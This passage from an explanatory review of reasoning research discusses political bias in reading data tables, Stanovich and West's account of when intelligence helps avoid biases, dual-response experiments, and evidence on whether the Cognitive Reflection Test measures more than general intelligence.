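Yu and Opfer did not plan their analysis of prior opinions in advance, and some of their results are strange. On both topics, more numerate people did better than others when the right answer was "increase" but worse when it was "decrease". On the skin cream problem, people were right more often when the data contradicted their opinion (61 per cent) than when the data agreed with it (37 per cent), the opposite of the usual bias. Neither result follows from any of the theories, so the study is weak evidence that skill makes people cling to their opinions. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs, in a larger and more representative sample, and found no such pattern.

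The topic and the period may matter as well. Yu and Opfer cite research in which more numerate people showed less bias about refugees and crime but more about gender quotas and company profits. People's opinions on an issue can also become more or less tied to their party over the years. These possibilities are hard to rule out, but an effect that reverses from one topic to another gives little support to a general rule that better reasoners read political data more selectively.

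### Is it a bias to trust one's prior beliefs?

People can get the gun table wrong without trying to protect their political identity. Those who have followed the debate over gun control for years should not abandon their view because of one table, and this table is weak evidence. If bans made no difference, a gap of 9 points between groups of 298 and 128 cities would arise by chance about one time in 20. The cities also chose whether to have a ban, so those with one may have differed from the rest in other ways. A well-informed person could read the figures correctly and still doubt that bans reduce crime.

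This defence works if participants thought they were being asked whether gun control reduces crime. But Kahan and colleagues asked which group of cities was more likely to see a decrease, and the answer depends only on comparing 75 with 84 per cent. Prior knowledge is irrelevant to that comparison, just as knowledge of whales is irrelevant to whether an argument about whales is valid. Some participants may have misunderstood or ignored the question, and their wrong answers can't be distinguished from those of people who misread the numbers.

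Another defence of selective reading is that people cannot check everything, so it makes sense to check surprising results first. Suppose a person is justifiably 90 per cent sure that bans reduce crime, studies always point to the truth, and a hasty reading of a table is right 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a hasty reading that agrees with the person's belief has a 97 per cent chance of being right, and one that disagrees has only a 31 per cent chance. Rechecking only the second is a good use of time, and it would produce the pattern that Kahan and colleagues predicted even if the person had no concern for political identity.

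However, someone who checks only unwelcome results will correct only the mistakes that count against their view. As with the doctor judging drug studies, this does little harm if their confidence in that view came from sound evidence. If it came from friends or party leaders, greater skill with numbers will not help, because they do not use it on the tables that seem to agree with them.

It is difficult to test whether identity or prior belief guides the answers, because experimenters can randomly assign people to different data tables but not to different parties or beliefs. In 2021 Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that the original result could arise if skilled reasoners rely more on what they already believe about the facts. Kahan argues that this confuses cause and effect, because loyalty to a group shapes both what people believe and how they judge new evidence.

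Some evidence shows that beliefs affect how people read data even without a political divide. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,500 Americans tables about face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other COVID-19 topics. Democrats and Republicans read them in much the same way, and numeracy did not create a divide. But when a table compared COVID-19 with seasonal flu, 86 per cent concluded that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, although only about half had seen figures that showed this. Most had heard that a cough was a symptom and seem to have answered from memory.

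Political identity may still have some effect of its own. When Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for prior beliefs, people were 8 points more likely to be right if the answer suited their politics, and a further 6 points more likely if it matched their beliefs about the topic. But survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the 8 points may reflect beliefs that the questions missed. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a paper by philosophers on how numeracy is supposed to make political bias worse, calls the science on whether the effect exists "hardly settled".

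### Fewer errors, the same lean

The evidence suggests that reasoning skill does not remove political bias, but not that it generally makes the bias worse. Skilled people are more accurate whether the correct answer is politically welcome or unwelcome, and the gap in accuracy between the two stays about the same. Stagnaro and colleagues had only about 470 people for each of their five topics, so skill could still increase bias on a particular issue. But the study best able to detect a general increase did not find one.

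Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel reached a similar result with data about climate change in *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024). They measured the size and direction of people's errors separately. More numerate people made smaller errors, but numeracy did not change how far people leaned towards their own attitude.

In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) showed British adults a table about whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism in German towns. They also measured participants' attachment to authority, tradition and conservative values. Among people who scored low on this scale, 71 per cent read the table correctly when it linked generous rules to less extremism, and 52 per cent when it linked them to more. Among high scorers, the figures were 31 and 54 per cent, a difference that just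 missed statistical significance.

Numeracy did not alter this bias, but the test was fairly weak, since it used only the 323 people with high or low scores on the scale. Numerate people did lose more accuracy on the political topic. The highly numerate were right 89 per cent of the time about skin cream and 68 per cent about prayer rooms, while the least numerate were right 41 and 47 per cent of the time. This does not show that skilled people are more partisan, because the least numerate were already below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

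Gustafsson and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by making the table easier to read. In their first experiment, with 974 people, they added a text that explained the calculation and gave the resulting percentages. Overall accuracy rose from 53 to 63 per cent, but the bias shrank only slightly, perhaps because many people did not read the text closely. In the second, with 1,004 people, they printed the percentages in the table, next to the numbers of towns, and the bias fell substantially. Yu and Opfer tried number lines, which show each group's proportion as part of a bar. These raised accuracy from 43 to 56 per cent but did not reduce the bias.

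## Why intelligence helps on some tasks and not on others

Intelligence helps people resist belief bias and denominator neglect, but not myside bias, or framing effects when they see only one version of a problem. To explain this, Stanovich and West argued in 2008 that a correct answer has three requirements, and that intelligence mainly helps people meet one of them.

### Mindware, detection and override

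Avoiding a biased answer requires mindware, detection and override. Mindware is learned knowledge, such as the rules of probability. Detection means noticing that the first answer to come to mind may be wrong. Override means suppressing that answer and working out a better one. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich divides failures to meet these requirements into gaps in mindware and "miserly" thinking, in which people save mental effort.

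Intelligence should help people avoid denominator neglect, the preference for a lottery with 9 winning tickets in 100 over one with 1 in 10. To choose well, a person has to know that the proportion matters, notice that the number of winners is misleading, and resist choosing by that number for long enough to compare 10 per cent with 9 per cent. Nearly every adult knows the rule, and both lotteries are in plain view, so people differ mainly in how well they resist the larger number.

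Overriding a first answer depends on decoupling, which means keeping a supposition apart from one's beliefs. Evans and Stanovich describe decoupling as highly correlated with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But decoupling does not help people who see no reason to doubt their first answer, or people who do not know the relevant rule and so have nothing better to replace that answer with. The table applies this reasoning to four tasks.

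| Task | Do most people know the rule? | Does anything signal that the first answer may be wrong? | Do abler people do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two lotteries | Yes | Yes, both options are in view | Yes |
| Judging the logic of an unbelievable argument | Yes | Yes, the instructions include a warning | Yes |
| Disease problem, one version only | Yes | No | No |
| AIDS test problem, in percentages | No | Not clearly | No |

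### Are cigarettes good for the health?

The second row of the table is belief bias. In one of Stanovich and West's examples, the premises are "All things that are smoked are good for the health" and "Cigarettes are smoked", and the conclusion is "Cigarettes are good for the health". The experimenters tell people to suppose that the premises are true, even if they seem false, and ask whether the conclusion follows, which it does.

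Because the conclusion is absurd, people are tempted to say that it does not follow. But the instructions include most of what they need to know about logical validity, along with a warning that the premises may look false. The remaining difficulty is to suppose that smoked things are healthy, keep that separate from the knowledge that smoking is harmful, and check the inference. People with higher ability scores do this better.

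Experiments on working memory support this explanation. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* (2020) describes one in which people solved syllogisms (arguments of this form) less well while making up random numbers, which occupies working memory, but no less well while tapping. In 2010, Jonathan Evans and colleagues tested the role of the warning and found that instructions to reason logically improved accuracy only among people with high cognitive capacity. Evans shares much of Stanovich's theory, so this test is not entirely independent.

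Students received no such warning when they graded arguments about abortion or wrote arguments about university fees, and ability made no difference to myside bias in either task. Toplak and Stanovich did not tell the students writing about fees that a lopsided list of arguments would count as a sign of bias. People are rarely told to ignore their own opinions outside a courtroom, so on this account intelligence should help less in everyday arguments than on a logic test.

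The comparison between syllogisms and abortion arguments is weak evidence by itself, because the tasks differ in more than their instructions. For example, only the syllogisms have a single right answer. Evans and colleagues' experiment is more informative because they varied the instructions.

### Knowing the rule

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, tested the role of mindware on 1,706 people recruited online. They first asked two simple questions about each of six rules of statistical reasoning. In one question about conjunctions, people ranked how likely it was that Sally's car had Bluetooth speakers, that it was green, and that both were true. Unlike Linda's description, this question contains no misleading stereotype. At least a day later, the same people tried two harder problems on each rule, including the Linda problem.

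Among people given no special instructions about how to think, those who missed both simple questions on a rule solved 26.5 per cent of the harder problems on it, while those who answered both correctly solved 68.5 per cent. Knowing another rule also predicted success, but when Lawson and colleagues put both in the same analysis, knowledge of the matching rule was about three times as strong a predictor as knowledge of another rule picked at random. If the simple questions had measured only general ability or careful reading, knowledge of the matching rule should have predicted success no better than knowledge of any other rule.

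The participants also took a four-question test of numeracy. Lawson and colleagues' estimates imply that, among people who knew the relevant rule, each extra correct answer raised the odds of solving a harder problem by about 32 per cent. It made almost no difference among those who had missed both simple questions. Two short tests of cognitive reflection showed the same pattern, though it was weaker. These results are what Stanovich and West would expect, although numeracy is only a partial measure of intelligence.

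Klaczynski (2014), in *Heuristics and biases*, similarly found that among 216 undergraduates, numeracy improved answers to probability problems only in those who also had relatively high general ability and a disposition to think things through. Knowing a rule helps little without the ability and inclination to apply it.

Just taking more time helps much less. Lawson and colleagues told some people to give the first answer that came to mind, told others to reflect deeply on each problem, and left a third group to work at their own pace. The quick group typically spent 25 seconds on each problem and solved 52 per cent of them, the reflective group spent 41 seconds and solved 62 per cent, and the third group spent 33 seconds and solved 59 per cent. The small advantage of reflection over an ordinary pace was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for which rules people knew.

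Reflection did not help people who knew the rule more than it helped others (p = .96), as it should have if people often know the rule but answer too hastily to use it. Perhaps people told to think hard still don't know which of their answers is wrong, or perhaps those who could correct themselves already did so at their normal pace. Haste may have done the most harm to people who knew the rule, but this effect was not significant (p = .08).

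### Noticing a conflict

To study detection, researchers need evidence that someone sensed something was wrong but still gave the biased answer. In *What makes us think?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) used response times. In a typical problem, one person is picked at random from a group of 995 politicians and 5 nannies and described only as "kind". The base rate points to a politician and the stereotype to a nanny. In other problems, both point to the same group. If people take longer to choose "nanny" when the base rate favours politicians than when it favours nannies, they have presumably noticed the conflict, even though they went with the stereotype.

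In the first experiment, students took 0.70 seconds on average when the base rate and the stereotype agreed. When the two conflicted, students who followed the stereotype took 1.10 seconds and those who followed the base rate took 1.26. Most of them therefore seem to have noticed the conflict.

Of the 58 students whose times the researchers could compare, ten (17 per cent) were no slower on conflicting problems. These ten chose the larger group only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the others. The proportion who miss the conflict may be higher than 17 per cent, because some people who notice nothing will be slightly slower on conflicting problems by chance, and a further 24 per cent were slower by only a tenth of a second or less.

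Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, with 60 students, compared extreme base rates such as 995 to 5 with moderate ones such as 700 to 300. With the moderate numbers, students who followed the stereotype slowed down by only 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the extreme ones, and 29 per cent did not slow down at all. But students needed about 0.7 seconds of extra time to reject the stereotype in both conditions. The moderate numbers therefore made the conflict harder to notice without making the first answer harder to override, which supports treating detection and override as separate steps.

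Evans suggested a different explanation for these times. Some people may lean towards stereotypes and others towards base rates, and they may hesitate whenever they go against their usual choice. If so, students should have chosen the larger group faster when the numbers were extreme, since they chose it more often, but they did not. This counts against Evans's idea as a full explanation of the second experiment, though the idea may explain some of the differences between people in both. Other critics, cited in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (2018), think that many wrong answers begin with a misunderstanding of the problem. Stanovich and West's three requirements barely account for this.

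In a third experiment, students who described themselves as more reflective and open-minded slowed down more when they gave the stereotyped answer to a problem whose base rates contradicted the stereotype, at least when the base rates were moderate (a correlation of .28). They were no slower when they overrode the stereotype. This fits Stanovich's view that noticing a possible error depends partly on thinking dispositions, which intelligence tests do not measure. But Pennycook and colleagues did not measure intelligence, so they could not show that it matters less than these dispositions.

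Detection also depends on mindware. In 2018 Darren Frey, Eric Johnson and Wim De Neys found that people who did well on simple problems about base rates and conjunctions were more likely to notice conflicts consistently in harder ones. A person who has never learned that base rates matter is unlikely to feel uneasy about ignoring them. The three requirements are therefore not independent, because the knowledge needed to solve a problem also helps a person doubt a wrong answer.

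### Right the first time

Stanovich and West assume that more intelligent people start with the same wrong answer as everyone else but are better at correcting it. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), using a method that resembles the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink used to print a word such as "red". Reading is so automatic that the word interferes with naming the colour more than the colour interferes with reading the word.

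In the first experiment, 112 students at the University of Saskatchewan judged 64 arguments. For each one, a cue indicated whether to judge the argument's logic or the believability of its conclusion. One argument had the premises that all cannons are pooblings and no pooblings are weapons, and the conclusion that some cannons are weapons. The conclusion is believable but does not follow. If the believable answer always comes to mind first, belief should interfere with judgements of logic, while logic should have little effect on judgements of belief.

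The researchers divided the students into four groups by a combined score from an intelligence test, a numeracy test, the CRT and a questionnaire on open-minded thinking. When logic and belief conflicted, the lowest group judged belief more accurately than logic, as the usual theory predicts, while the higher groups judged logic more accurately. The logical answer seems to have come to mind so readily for the higher groups that it interfered when they tried to ignore it.

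The second experiment, with 224 students, used descriptions of people from groups with extreme base rates, such as 997 to 3. Students estimated probabilities either from the statistics or from their beliefs about the kind of person described. The pattern was the same, even among the half of students who had only five seconds to respond. If higher ability helped only by making people better at slow self-correction, the deadline should have removed much of the advantage.

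The deadline was less strict than it sounds. The students had seen the parts of each problem for a total of 15 seconds before the clock started, so they could have worked out both answers before they knew which one the researchers wanted. About 27 per cent of answers still came too late, and when Thompson and colleagues included these, the pattern in the deadline group was only marginally significant (p = .059). The problems were also easy, with lopsided numbers and fairly simple arguments. Thompson and colleagues do not expect even able people to have correct intuitions about harder problems, and they accept that slow correction may still explain some of the link between ability and reasoning.

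De Neys and other researchers have since measured first answers more directly by having people answer each problem twice. People must give the first answer quickly while holding something else in memory, which should prevent much deliberation. In *Adieu Bias* (2024), an experiment on training French speakers to avoid bias, participants had three seconds to answer each base-rate problem while remembering the positions of four dots in a grid. They then answered again with more time to think.

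In early work with this method by Bence Bago and De Neys, people gave the logical answer straight away about 30 per cent of the time, and started with a wrong answer and corrected it about 10 per cent of the time, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. On those figures, about three in four correct final answers were correct from the start. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that cognitive capacity correlated .44 with giving a correct first answer and .22 with correcting a wrong one.

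The gap between these correlations could partly reflect how researchers count corrections. Suppose an able person gets six of ten problems right at first and corrects two of the other four, while a less able person gets two right at first and corrects two of the other eight. Both made two corrections, but the able person corrected half of their errors and the other only a quarter. It is therefore fairer to measure override as the share of wrong first answers that people correct than to divide corrections by all answers. Even so, the correlation of .44 is hard to explain if abler people begin with the same wrong answers as everyone else.

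A quick correct answer may not show a grasp of logic. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) compares the idea that people have an intuitive sense of logic with a simpler possibility, that they respond to surface features of an argument, such as a match between the wording of the premises and the conclusion. One piece of evidence for intuitive logic is that people tend to rate valid arguments as more likeable, even when nobody has asked them about logic. But *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025) cites experiments in which people with less working memory available were worse at telling valid from invalid arguments, even when they were only rating how much they liked them. This suggests that some supposedly intuitive judgements still involve effort.

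More intelligent people may also approach the task differently. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* (2024) distinguishes people who look for a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, from people who estimate how likely the conclusion is. Those who looked for counterexamples scored about half a standard deviation higher on measures of IQ, cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking. One counterexample proves an argument invalid even if its conclusion is believable, so people who use this strategy may have less need to suppress their beliefs. *When fast logic meets slow belief* (2016) suggests that belief bias may be an average over people who use different strategies.

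These findings change the explanation for the pattern more than the pattern itself. If abler people have learned rules such as "look at the proportions" so well that the rules come to mind unprompted, intelligence helps partly through what people learned and practised years before the experiment. It would still make little difference on the AIDS problem, because few people of any ability have practised Bayes' rule. It would also not help someone who reads only one version of the disease problem, because no rule of logic or arithmetic makes either programme the right answer.

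In 2018 Stanovich adapted his account along these lines, proposing that mindware varies in how automatic it is. A person may lack a rule entirely, know it but have to apply it with effort, or know it so well that it supplies the first answer. Detection and override matter mainly in the second case. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys argues more broadly that theorists have been wrong to treat some answers as reachable only through deliberation. Charbit, Boissin and De Neys (2024) examined the same issue for intelligence tests in *Sound Intuiting in Intelligence Tests*, where 100 people solved puzzles like those in Raven's matrices, giving a quick answer and then a considered one. If people solve many such puzzles at first sight, a high score does not reflect only skill at slow reasoning.

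### What could prove the account wrong

Stanovich and West's account implies that ability should not help people apply a rule they do not know, and Lawson and colleagues' results for numeracy support this. It also implies that a warning should strengthen the link between ability and success. Researchers could test this by asking half of their participants to ignore their own views on abortion while grading arguments, after checking that everyone understood what a fair grade was. If the more able people in that half still favoured their own side as much as the less able did, the lack of a warning could not explain why intelligence fails to reduce myside bias.

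The original version of the account also implies that a tight deadline should shrink the advantage of abler people, because it leaves them less time for override. Thompson and colleagues' second experiment went against this prediction. Stanovich's idea of automatic mindware explains the result by suggesting that abler people had learned the rule so thoroughly that they didn't need time for override. But it also makes the account harder to test, because the account now fits the evidence whether or not the advantage shrinks under time pressure.

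The same problem affects the table of four tasks. Researchers often know whether more able people do better on a task before they decide whether it contains a signal. The lottery problem, for example, has no explicit warning. Stanovich and West can reply that seeing the two lotteries side by side is a sufficient signal, but if ability had made no difference, they could have said that nothing alerted people to the error.

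*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) raises the same difficulty. Making syllogisms harder to read, without changing their logic, seemed to remove the usual link between ability and the effect of beliefs on accuracy. A defender of the override explanation could plausibly say that the effort of reading used up the working memory that abler people need for override. But if the link had become stronger, the same defender could have said that abler people had more capacity to spare.

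Critics of theories that divide thinking into two types have long complained of this looseness, and Gigerenzer has called such theories a step backwards from precise ones. Evans and Stanovich reply that a correlation with cognitive ability is typical of Type 2 thinking but not part of its definition, so a task on which ability makes no difference does not refute the theory. This is a fair defence of the distinction between the two types, but it leaves no firm way to test the explanation of when intelligence helps.

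Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the requirements separately, before they look at who gets the hard problems right. Lawson and colleagues did this for mindware, and Pennycook and colleagues for detection. In 2020 Jakub Šrol and De Neys measured knowledge of the relevant rules with eight problems that had no tempting wrong answer, and also tested numeracy and reasoning with abstract patterns. People who scored higher on the ability tests knew the rules better, but this knowledge was the best single predictor of who avoided the biased answers.

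## Does the Cognitive Reflection Test measure more than IQ?

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is the usual test of how well people notice and override a tempting wrong answer. It takes a couple of minutes, and high scorers are better at avoiding some biases. Stanovich and those who agree with him take this as a sign that good judgement depends on something IQ tests leave out. Critics think that the CRT is itself a short test of mathematics or intelligence, and that its success is therefore just another case of one mental test predicting another.

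### The bat and the ball

In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two others. In one, people work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, though many say 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people work out when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, though many say 24. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students. A third solved none of the problems and 17 per cent solved all three. Even at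 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, only 48 per cent solved all three.

Frederick proposed that the CRT measures the "ability or disposition" to resist giving the first response that comes to mind. He had some evidence that the wrong answer does come first. People often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 next to it, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents thought that 92 per cent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents thought that 62 per cent would, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves. People also did much better on a similar problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, because no answer comes easily to mind (the bagel costs 12 cents).

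CRT scores correlated .43 with the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test that employers use, and .44 with the SAT. Among people who solved all three CRT problems, 60 per cent preferred $3,800 next month to $3,400 this month, compared with 35 per cent of those who solved none. High scorers were also about twice as likely to prefer a 15 per cent chance of $1 million to a certain $500. Across all the choices about waiting for money and other rewards, CRT scores had a weak correlation of .12 with patience, while Wonderlic scores had none.

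Men averaged 1.47 on the CRT and women 1.03, although they did about equally well on the Wonderlic. Men did slightly better on the mathematics part of the SAT, but they still scored higher on the CRT when Frederick controlled for this. The CRT therefore seems to measure something the Wonderlic does not, though that could be a mathematical skill that self-reported SAT scores capture imperfectly.

### Predicting bias after controlling for intelligence

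In 2011 Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Stanovich tested whether the CRT predicts biases only because it measures intelligence. They gave 346 people, most of them undergraduates, 15 bias problems, including ones on framing, sunk costs and the conjunction fallacy, and five arguments in which logic conflicted with belief. They combined the results into a single score for rational thinking. The CRT correlated .49 with this score, and a short intelligence test of vocabulary and abstract patterns correlated .41.

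The researchers then added groups of predictors one at a time. The intelligence test explained 17.3 per cent of the variance in rational thinking. Three tests of executive functions (the mental control used to switch between tasks, ignore distractions and keep information in mind) added 5.6 points, and questionnaires on thinking dispositions added 2.1. The CRT, entered last, added 11.2 points. When the researchers entered intelligence last instead, it added only 4.2.

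Because working memory is so closely related to intelligence, the researchers repeated the analysis with their working memory test counted as part of intelligence. The predictors now explained 35.6 per cent of the variance, divided as follows.

| What explains the variance in rational thinking | Share of variance (per cent) |
|---|---|
| CRT alone | 10.8 |
| Intelligence and working memory alone | 7.4 |
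| Thinking dispositions alone | 1.6 |
| Overlap between the CRT and intelligence | 10.2 |
| Other overlaps | 5.6 |

Toplak and colleagues explained what the CRT measures beyond IQ by the difference between what people can do and what they usually do. People taking an IQ test know that it calls for their best effort, while on the CRT some settle for the first answer because it seems good enough. Ability and usual performance can differ a great deal in other areas too. A 1988 study of supermarket cashiers, for example, found that how fast they could work had little to do with how fast they usually worked.

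Measurement error is one of two other explanations that could account for much of the 10.8 per cent. Suppose the CRT measures only general intelligence, and that true intelligence correlates .70 with both the CRT and the intelligence test, and .60 with rational thinking. The intelligence test alone would explain about 18 per cent of the variance in rational thinking, and adding the CRT would raise this to about 24 per cent. The CRT would seem to contribute 6 points of its own, but only because two noisy measures of intelligence predict better than one. The actual contribution of 10.8 points was larger, so measurement error is unlikely to explain all of it.

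The other explanation is mathematical ability. All three CRT problems are mathematical, and so are several of the bias problems. The intelligence test had no mathematical part, and the working memory test required only single-digit addition.

### A good maths test?

Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, pointed out that people need numerical ability to solve CRT problems, whatever else they need. They split the test into two parts, resisting the tempting answer and calculating correctly. According to Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, the part for resisting the tempting answer did not help predict people's decisions after controlling for numerical skill.

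Attali and Bar-Hillel then compared CRT problems with ordinary mathematics practice problems for a graduate admissions test. Some of the mathematics problems also had a tempting wrong answer. The researchers identified these by response time, because people who got them wrong had typically answered at least 10 seconds faster than people who got them right. In the first study, 252 online workers solved 24 problems of all these kinds, along with most of the bias problems from Toplak and colleagues' study. The latent factors for the CRT and mathematics problems correlated .90. In the second study, of 1,286 people preparing for the admissions test, the correlation was .92.

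Mathematics problems without a tempting wrong answer also predicted bias about as well as CRT problems did. In the first study, the five best of them correlated .52 with the score on the bias problems and choices, the same as five CRT problems. In the second, the correlations were .48 for the mathematics problems and .54 for the CRT problems, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .07). Attali and Bar-Hillel concluded that CRT problems are just excellent mathematics problems.

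Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, reached a similar conclusion with 506 students in Zagreb. They compared a ten-problem CRT with a numeracy test that has no tempting wrong answers, and found that largely the same traits accounted for performance on both. They also tested students on arguments that invite belief bias, and those scores correlated much less with other measures after the researchers controlled for numeracy. Because the arguments need no mathematics, this suggests that the numeracy test partly measures general intelligence, not only skill with numbers.

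Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, combined the results of many studies, with up to 20,307 people for a single correlation. General intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in cognitive reflection. The researchers found no evidence of a separate factor for reflection. This was true for both verbal and numerical versions of the CRT, so the link with intelligence does not depend on the test's arithmetic.

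The remaining 31 per cent could include a tendency to reflect, but if so, it seems to have limited practical value. *Cognitive reflection and general mental ability as predictors of job performance* (Salgado, Otero and Moscoso, 2019) found that the CRT predicted students' grades and people's job ratings about as well as an intelligence test, but added only a little to the intelligence test's predictions.

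### Twins and a single factor

*Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study by the psychologist Timothy Bates of 1,570 people from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study. They took the CRT and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and patterns in sequences of letters and numbers. Bates compared three statistical models, described in *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary on the forum of the IQ-test company RiotIQ. In the first, the CRT measures an ability completely separate from intelligence; in the second, it measures both intelligence and something specific to the test; and in the third, it is one more test of general intelligence, like vocabulary.

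The third model fitted best. The CRT loaded heavily on the same factor as the other tests, and adding a separate factor for rationality did not explain people's scores any better. Bates called the CRT "really a great little IQ test!"

Bates used twins to test whether the same genes influence CRT and intelligence scores. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half. If one twin's intelligence score predicts the other's CRT score better among identical pairs than among fraternal ones, the same genes probably influence both. Bates found that much of the overlap between the two scores was genetic.

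This does not by itself show that the two are the same ability, because the same genes can influence different traits. The comparison of models is more direct evidence, but it depends on a CRT with only a few questions. A test that short contains little information about anything beyond the general factor, so a small tendency to reflect could exist but be hard to detect.

### Two sides design a test together

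*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) is an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with opposing views design together so that neither side can later dismiss the method. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel thought the CRT was just a mathematics test. The team also included Frederick, who created the CRT, and Kahneman.

In one study, 4,407 people took a new CRT of eight problems online. In one problem, a dog and a cat weigh 100 pounds together and the dog weighs 86 pounds. The difference between their weights is 72 pounds, but 54 per cent of people said 14, the weight of the cat. The participants also attempted eight mathematics problems from a graduate admissions test, which were about as hard but had no strongly tempting wrong answer. Scores on the two tests correlated .75, or .88 after correction for measurement error.

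The researchers then used both tests to predict four things:

- Numeracy, which they measured with simple arithmetic.
- Beliefs, such as acceptance of evolution and rejection of religion, the paranormal and impressive-sounding nonsense.
- Preferences about risk and about waiting for money, like those in Frederick's original study.
- Reflection, which they measured with eight trick questions that needed little or no mathematics.

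The table shows how well each test predicted these outcomes when the other was held constant. A figure of .20 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on that test tend to score 0.2 standard deviations higher on the outcome. In the last two columns, the researchers removed measurement error from the mathematics test but not from the CRT, which gives the mathematics test an advantage.

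| Outcome | Maths test | CRT | Maths test, error removed | CRT, not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | .51 | .22 | .67 | .06 |
| Beliefs | .17 | .29 | .21 | .24 |
| Preferences | .09 | .23 | .11 | .21 |
| Reflection without maths | .12 | .46 | .17 | .42 |

Even after correction for measurement error, the CRT predicted numeracy less well than the mathematics test did, but it predicted everything else better. The noise in Toplak and colleagues' study therefore cannot explain the CRT's advantage over the mathematics test. Meyer and colleagues also found that the mathematics test and the trick questions together accounted for all of the CRT's ability to predict numeracy, beliefs and preferences. They concluded that the CRT measures mathematical skill and a tendency to reflect, though they acknowledge that their strongest claims depend heavily on the corrections for measurement error.

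Attali and Bar-Hillel found no such advantage in 2020, perhaps because they mostly predicted answers to statistical problems, on which mathematical skill helps. Their samples were also much smaller.

### A second chance

Meyer and colleagues used a dual-response method to find out why the CRT had this advantage. After people had answered the other questions, the researchers showed them which CRT and mathematics problems they had got wrong and let them try again. People didn't need to be reflective to notice their mistakes, because the researchers pointed them out, unlike in De Neys's two-answer experiments. The second score should therefore depend more on mathematical skill and less on a tendency to question one's first answer.

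The second score should predict people's preferences better than the first if the CRT predicts them because it measures mathematical skill, and worse if it predicts them because it measures reflection. When the researchers used both scores together, the first predicted preferences (.28) and the second did not (.02). The pattern was the same for the trick questions (.48 and .08) and reversed for numeracy (.11 and .55). These results support the idea that the first score includes a tendency to reflect.

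But the two scores did about equally well for beliefs (.21 and .23). Many studies have linked the CRT to religious and paranormal beliefs, and this result does not clearly show that the link comes more from reflection than from ability.

The second chance also showed that many errors have little to do with haste. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so people corrected fewer than a quarter of the problems they had missed. An earlier paper by Andrew Meyer and Frederick (2023) found that people also often kept their wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem, in 59 studies with more than 73,000 participants. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, reports that almost half of online participants stuck with 10 cents even after the researchers told them it was wrong. Meyer and Frederick called these people "hopeless".

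Meyer and Frederick also found that most people seem to get the wrong answer by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and that they often know they did this. The answer is therefore less automatic than the usual account suggests. Some people also get the right answer without any second thoughts, as in De Neys's experiments. Byrd and colleagues asked people to think aloud during reflection tests and found that between 20 and 80 per cent of correct answers, depending on the problem, involved no reflection, with the highest rates for the bat-and-ball problem. A person can therefore fail the CRT after thinking hard or pass it without thinking much, so the score alone does not show how much someone reflected.

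### Problems without a trap

If the CRT mainly measures resistance to tempting answers, it should matter less on tasks without them. Andreas Glöckner and Marc Jekel of the University of Cologne tested this in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), with 249 people, mostly students. Each made 250 choices between two stocks. Four sources predicted whether each stock would do well, and the screen showed how reliable each source was (for example, right 78 times out of 100). Participants earned 4 cents each time they made the best choice, defined as the stock that Bayes' rule favoured when the sources were treated as independent.

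People with higher scores on a seven-problem CRT made the best choice more often (a correlation of .32), although nothing in the task was misleading. The CRT also correlated .62 with a 16-question intelligence test. When Glöckner and Jekel allowed for intelligence, age and sex, the link between the CRT and good choices fell to .14 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .063). The link between intelligence and good choices was .28.

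Other results from Cologne suggest that the CRT does not measure careful habits. High scorers spent no longer than low scorers on the stock choices or on the CRT itself. They did not describe themselves as more diligent, perfectionist or prudent, though people are imperfect judges of their own prudence. They were also no less averse to risk, which differs from Frederick's findings, but they chose more consistently between gambles. The sample of 249 was modest, but the results fit better with the CRT measuring an ability to handle information accurately than a habit of stopping to think.

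### Do the twin study and the collaboration conflict?

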